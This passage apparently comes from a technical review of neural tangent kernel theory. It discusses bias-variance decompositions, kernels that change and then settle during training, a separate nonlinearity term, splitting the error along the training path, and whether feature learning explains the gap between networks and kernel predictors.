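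The training distribution makes memorisation the target f*, so the missing higher-degree terms count as bias. This bias is useful on new tasks, so lower bias on the training distribution can accompany higher error there. The decomposition alone would not show this, because it measures error on new inputs from the training distribution.

Transformers, which do change their features, followed a similar order. Turnbull and Simon trained 12-layer transformers on pools of 256 tasks with the same mean and covariance but different fourth cumulants, which measure departure from a Gaussian shape. Those trained on an ordinary random pool generalised and then began to memorise. Reducing the fourth cumulant to 0.3 of its usual size delayed memorisation, and with a fourth cumulant of zero the transformer kept generalising throughout training.

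Given these results, this form of in-context learning is no longer evidence that feature learning is necessary, though Turnbull and Simon say that feature learning makes it more efficient. The kernel needs about L²d²/2 contexts to learn the degree-3 term, which is 8,192 for L = 16 and d = 8, but 500 billion for L = d = 1,000. The theory covers only linear tasks with Gaussian inputs.

### A kernel that changes and then settles

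A weaker form of premise 1 is that a network behaves like a kernel predictor after an initial period in which the kernel changes. Chiefa, Del Debbio and Kenway (2025), in *Quantitative Understanding of PDF Fits and their Uncertainties*, found this in networks trained to fit parton distribution functions, which describe how the quarks and gluons inside a proton share its momentum. Physicists cannot measure these functions directly, so the network has to reconstruct them from measurements of their weighted integrals.

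On a grid of 50 points, the integrals become a matrix A that turns function values f into predicted measurements. Gradient flow on the squared loss then gives

df/dt = ΘₜAᵀC⁻¹(Y − Af),

where Θₜ is the network's current NTK on the grid, Y holds the measurements and C is their covariance. If Θₜ stops changing, this equation has a closed-form solution,

fₜ = U(t)f₀ + V(t)Y,

with one matrix acting on the starting function and another on the data.

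In one experiment, 100 small tanh networks, with hidden layers of 25 and 20 units, were trained for 50,000 steps on synthetic data from a known function. During roughly the first 20,000 steps, the kernel changed by up to 6% from one recorded step to the next. Its third, fourth and fifth eigenvalues grew by a factor of ten to a hundred, and its leading eigenvectors turned towards directions that the measurements constrain. After that, the kernel nearly stopped changing. The amount of noise in the data had little effect on this pattern.

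The closed-form solution, started from the network's state when the kernel was frozen, matched the final fit more closely when the kernel was frozen later in training. Chiefa and colleagues also applied kernels from late in training to freshly initialised networks. The solution then approached the true function faster than ordinary training did, but with kernels from early in training it could not reach that function. The kernel therefore contained most of what the network had learned about the problem.

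The variance of the fits had one part from the starting functions and one from the data, which correspond to the initialisation term and the noise term. By the end of training, the data part dominated where measurements existed. When the networks also received the logarithm of the input, the part from the starting functions dominated at small inputs, where there were no measurements. The formula for fixed inputs predicts the same behaviour far from the training data.

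The average of V(t)Y differed from the product of the separate averages of V(t) and Y at every training time tested, so the late kernel depends on the noise in the data that produced it. This limits how far the old formulas apply, because the predictions are linear in the labels only if one treats the kernel as given, and the noise term σ²‖w‖² requires weights w that are independent of the noise. The study also simplifies real fits by using one combination of parton distributions and plain gradient descent.

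### A separate term for nonlinearity

One could add any difference between the kernel predictor and the network to the bias-variance decomposition as a further term. In *Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel*, Mahowald, Bell and colleagues (2026) do this for kernel regression with gradients taken at the trained weights. They fit the regression to the network's outputs and measure error against those outputs, not the true target.

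They go from the network to the kernel predictor in three steps:

- Replace the network by the best linear function of its gradients, given unlimited data. The mean squared difference is (1 − R²) times the variance of the network's outputs, where R² is the share of that variance the linear function captures. This is the nonlinearity term.
- Add a ridge, still with unlimited data. The difference is their bias term.
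- Replace the unlimited data by n examples. The difference is their variance term.

By the triangle inequality, the root-mean-square disagreement is at most the sum of the three root-mean-square differences. This bound holds without approximation, even if the kernel is not constant. The nonlinearity term is a sensible measure of how far a network is from its linearisation at the trained weights.

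The other two terms do not match the bias and variance used so far. Their squared bias is

Σᵢ ((δ/n)/(λᵢ + δ/n))²vᵢ²,

which is the full bias B with the effective ridge κ replaced by δ/n. With a small ridge, κ is much larger than δ/n, because n examples cannot determine all the coefficients. Mahowald and colleagues bound the variance by treating the nonlinear remainder as independent noise and replacing the sample covariance of the gradients by its exact value. Consider a network that is exactly linear in 1,000 gradient features with equal eigenvalues, fitted with 500 examples and no ridge. Their formulas give no bias and no variance, but the eigenvalue formulas give an error of half the network's output power. The estimates are reliable only when n is large compared with the number of features that matter.

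The experiments measured total agreement between the kernel predictor and the network, not the separate bias and variance terms. For a ResNet-18 classifying images from ten ImageNet classes, Mahowald and colleagues compressed the training data to 500 synthetic images and then to five combined gradients. The resulting kernel predictor had 76% accuracy and chose the same class as the network for 78% of test images. A few gradients can therefore reproduce much of a trained network's behaviour, but this does not explain why the network generalises, because a regression fitted to the network's outputs reproduces its errors as well as its correct predictions.

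### Splitting the error along the training path

Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, take a different approach and keep the changing kernel. Under gradient flow on squared loss, the training errors rₜ at any time are a linear function of the initial ones, rₜ = Pₜr₀, where Pₜ accumulates the effect of the kernel matrices up to time t. For a constant kernel, Pₜ is e^(−Kt). Integrating the change in the output at a new input x up to the end of training at time T gives

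f̂(x) = f₀(x) + w·(y − f₀(X)), with w = ∫ Pₜᵀkₜ(x) dt.

This has the same form as the fixed-kernel predictor, but w now depends on the whole training path. Inserting y = f*(X) + ε splits the error into

f₀(x) + w·(f*(X) − f₀(X)) − f*(x), which they call the bias, and w·ε, the effect of label noise.

The noise can be divided further by its direction in the space of training labels. The *reservoir* contains the directions along which training never reduced the error, and the *signal channel* contains the rest. Noise in the reservoir has no effect on any test prediction. The proof requires gradient flow, squared loss and a network that is twice differentiable in its weights, which excludes ReLU. The network can have any width, and its kernel can change by any amount during training.

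How much the reservoir explains depends on how much of the label noise it contains. For squared loss, the formulas imply that a direction h is in the reservoir only if ‖P_T h‖ = ‖h‖, which means training has not shrunk the error along h at all. If the kernel matrix stays invertible, no such direction exists, and all the label noise is in the signal channel. Directions with small eigenvalues behave approximately like a reservoir if training stops early. But once a network has fitted every noisy label, the noise must be harmless for another reason, such as the spreading over many eigenfunctions that brings E0 close to 1.

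The split is also an identity for a single run, not an average over noise. The three-term formula required w to be independent of ε, but when the kernel changes, w can depend on ε, and the noise contribution need not average to zero. For example, suppose the one-weight model f(x) = θx + θ²x² starts from θ = 0 and is trained on the single input x = 1. A label of 0.75 leads to θ = 0.5 and a prediction of 2 at x = 2, so w = 2.67. A label of 2 leads to θ = 1 and a prediction of 6, so w = 3. If the noise-free label is 1.375 and the noise is equally likely to be −0.625 or 0.625, w·ε is −1.67 or 1.88, with an average of 0.10. The first term, called the bias, also varies with the noise.

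Litman and Guo measured how much the kernel changed in a network that was far from lazy. The change peaked at 4.8 times the kernel's initial size and settled at 2.4 times. Test outputs computed from the movement of the training outputs had a correlation of 0.991 with the actual test outputs and a relative error of 0.165. The theorem makes this relation exact under gradient flow, so the experiment mainly checks the numerical implementation. The calculation uses the gradients at the test inputs throughout training, so it does not forecast the test outputs in advance.

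They also prove that no measurement on the training inputs can replace those gradients. Adding a smooth function of the input and the weights that is zero at every training input but not at some test input changes the network's test prediction without changing its training path. Ruling this out requires an assumption about how smooth the network is between training inputs, and their bound is useful only when the data have few dimensions relative to that smoothness.

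They argue that stochastic gradient descent favours real patterns over noise inside the signal channel, because a real pattern pushes the weights in a consistent direction while the noise from random batches partly cancels. The proof assumes that swapping two training examples hardly changes the gradients. From this argument they developed an optimiser that skips weights whose gradients differ too much between examples. On a modular division task, it brought a small transformer to 95% held-out accuracy in 5,950 steps instead of 29,450. This result supports the optimiser but does not test whether the error split is the right explanation.

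### Does feature learning explain the gap?

The theoretical case for feature learning is that, for targets with one hidden direction, symmetry alone implies a lower bound that limits the initial kernel, and gradient descent on the hidden weights overcomes this limit by finding the direction. Experiments by Atanasov and colleagues also support feature learning, since regression with a network's final kernel reproduced its test error in both lazy and feature-learning networks. If the initial kernel does not account for that error, the change in the kernel must explain the difference. In one example of such a change, Wei and colleagues found that pretraining moved more of an image task's power into the leading eigenfunctions.

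Showing that a network's kernel changed does not by itself explain why the network does better. The lower bound assumes inputs with no preferred direction, but real images have preferred directions, which Karkada and colleagues used to predict the learning curves of fixed kernels. If the useful directions also have high variance, a fixed kernel finds them without feature learning. The measured gaps are also hard to interpret. The poor accuracy of the lazy network of Chizat and colleagues came partly from slow training. For fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues closed the gap to the kernel by averaging networks, which removes variance but does not alter each network's features. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also found tasks on which the kernel's change made generalisation worse.

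The two sides disagree mainly about which kind of target is typical. Feature learning explains the gap between networks and kernel predictors when the target depends on a few directions that the input covariance does not reveal, because in that case both the kernel's limit and the network's advantage can be derived mathematically. For natural images, it is still unknown how much of the gap feature learning explains. Measuring this would require training networks and kernel predictors with the same architecture to convergence, both starting from zero output, on targets whose relevant input directions range from high to low variance.
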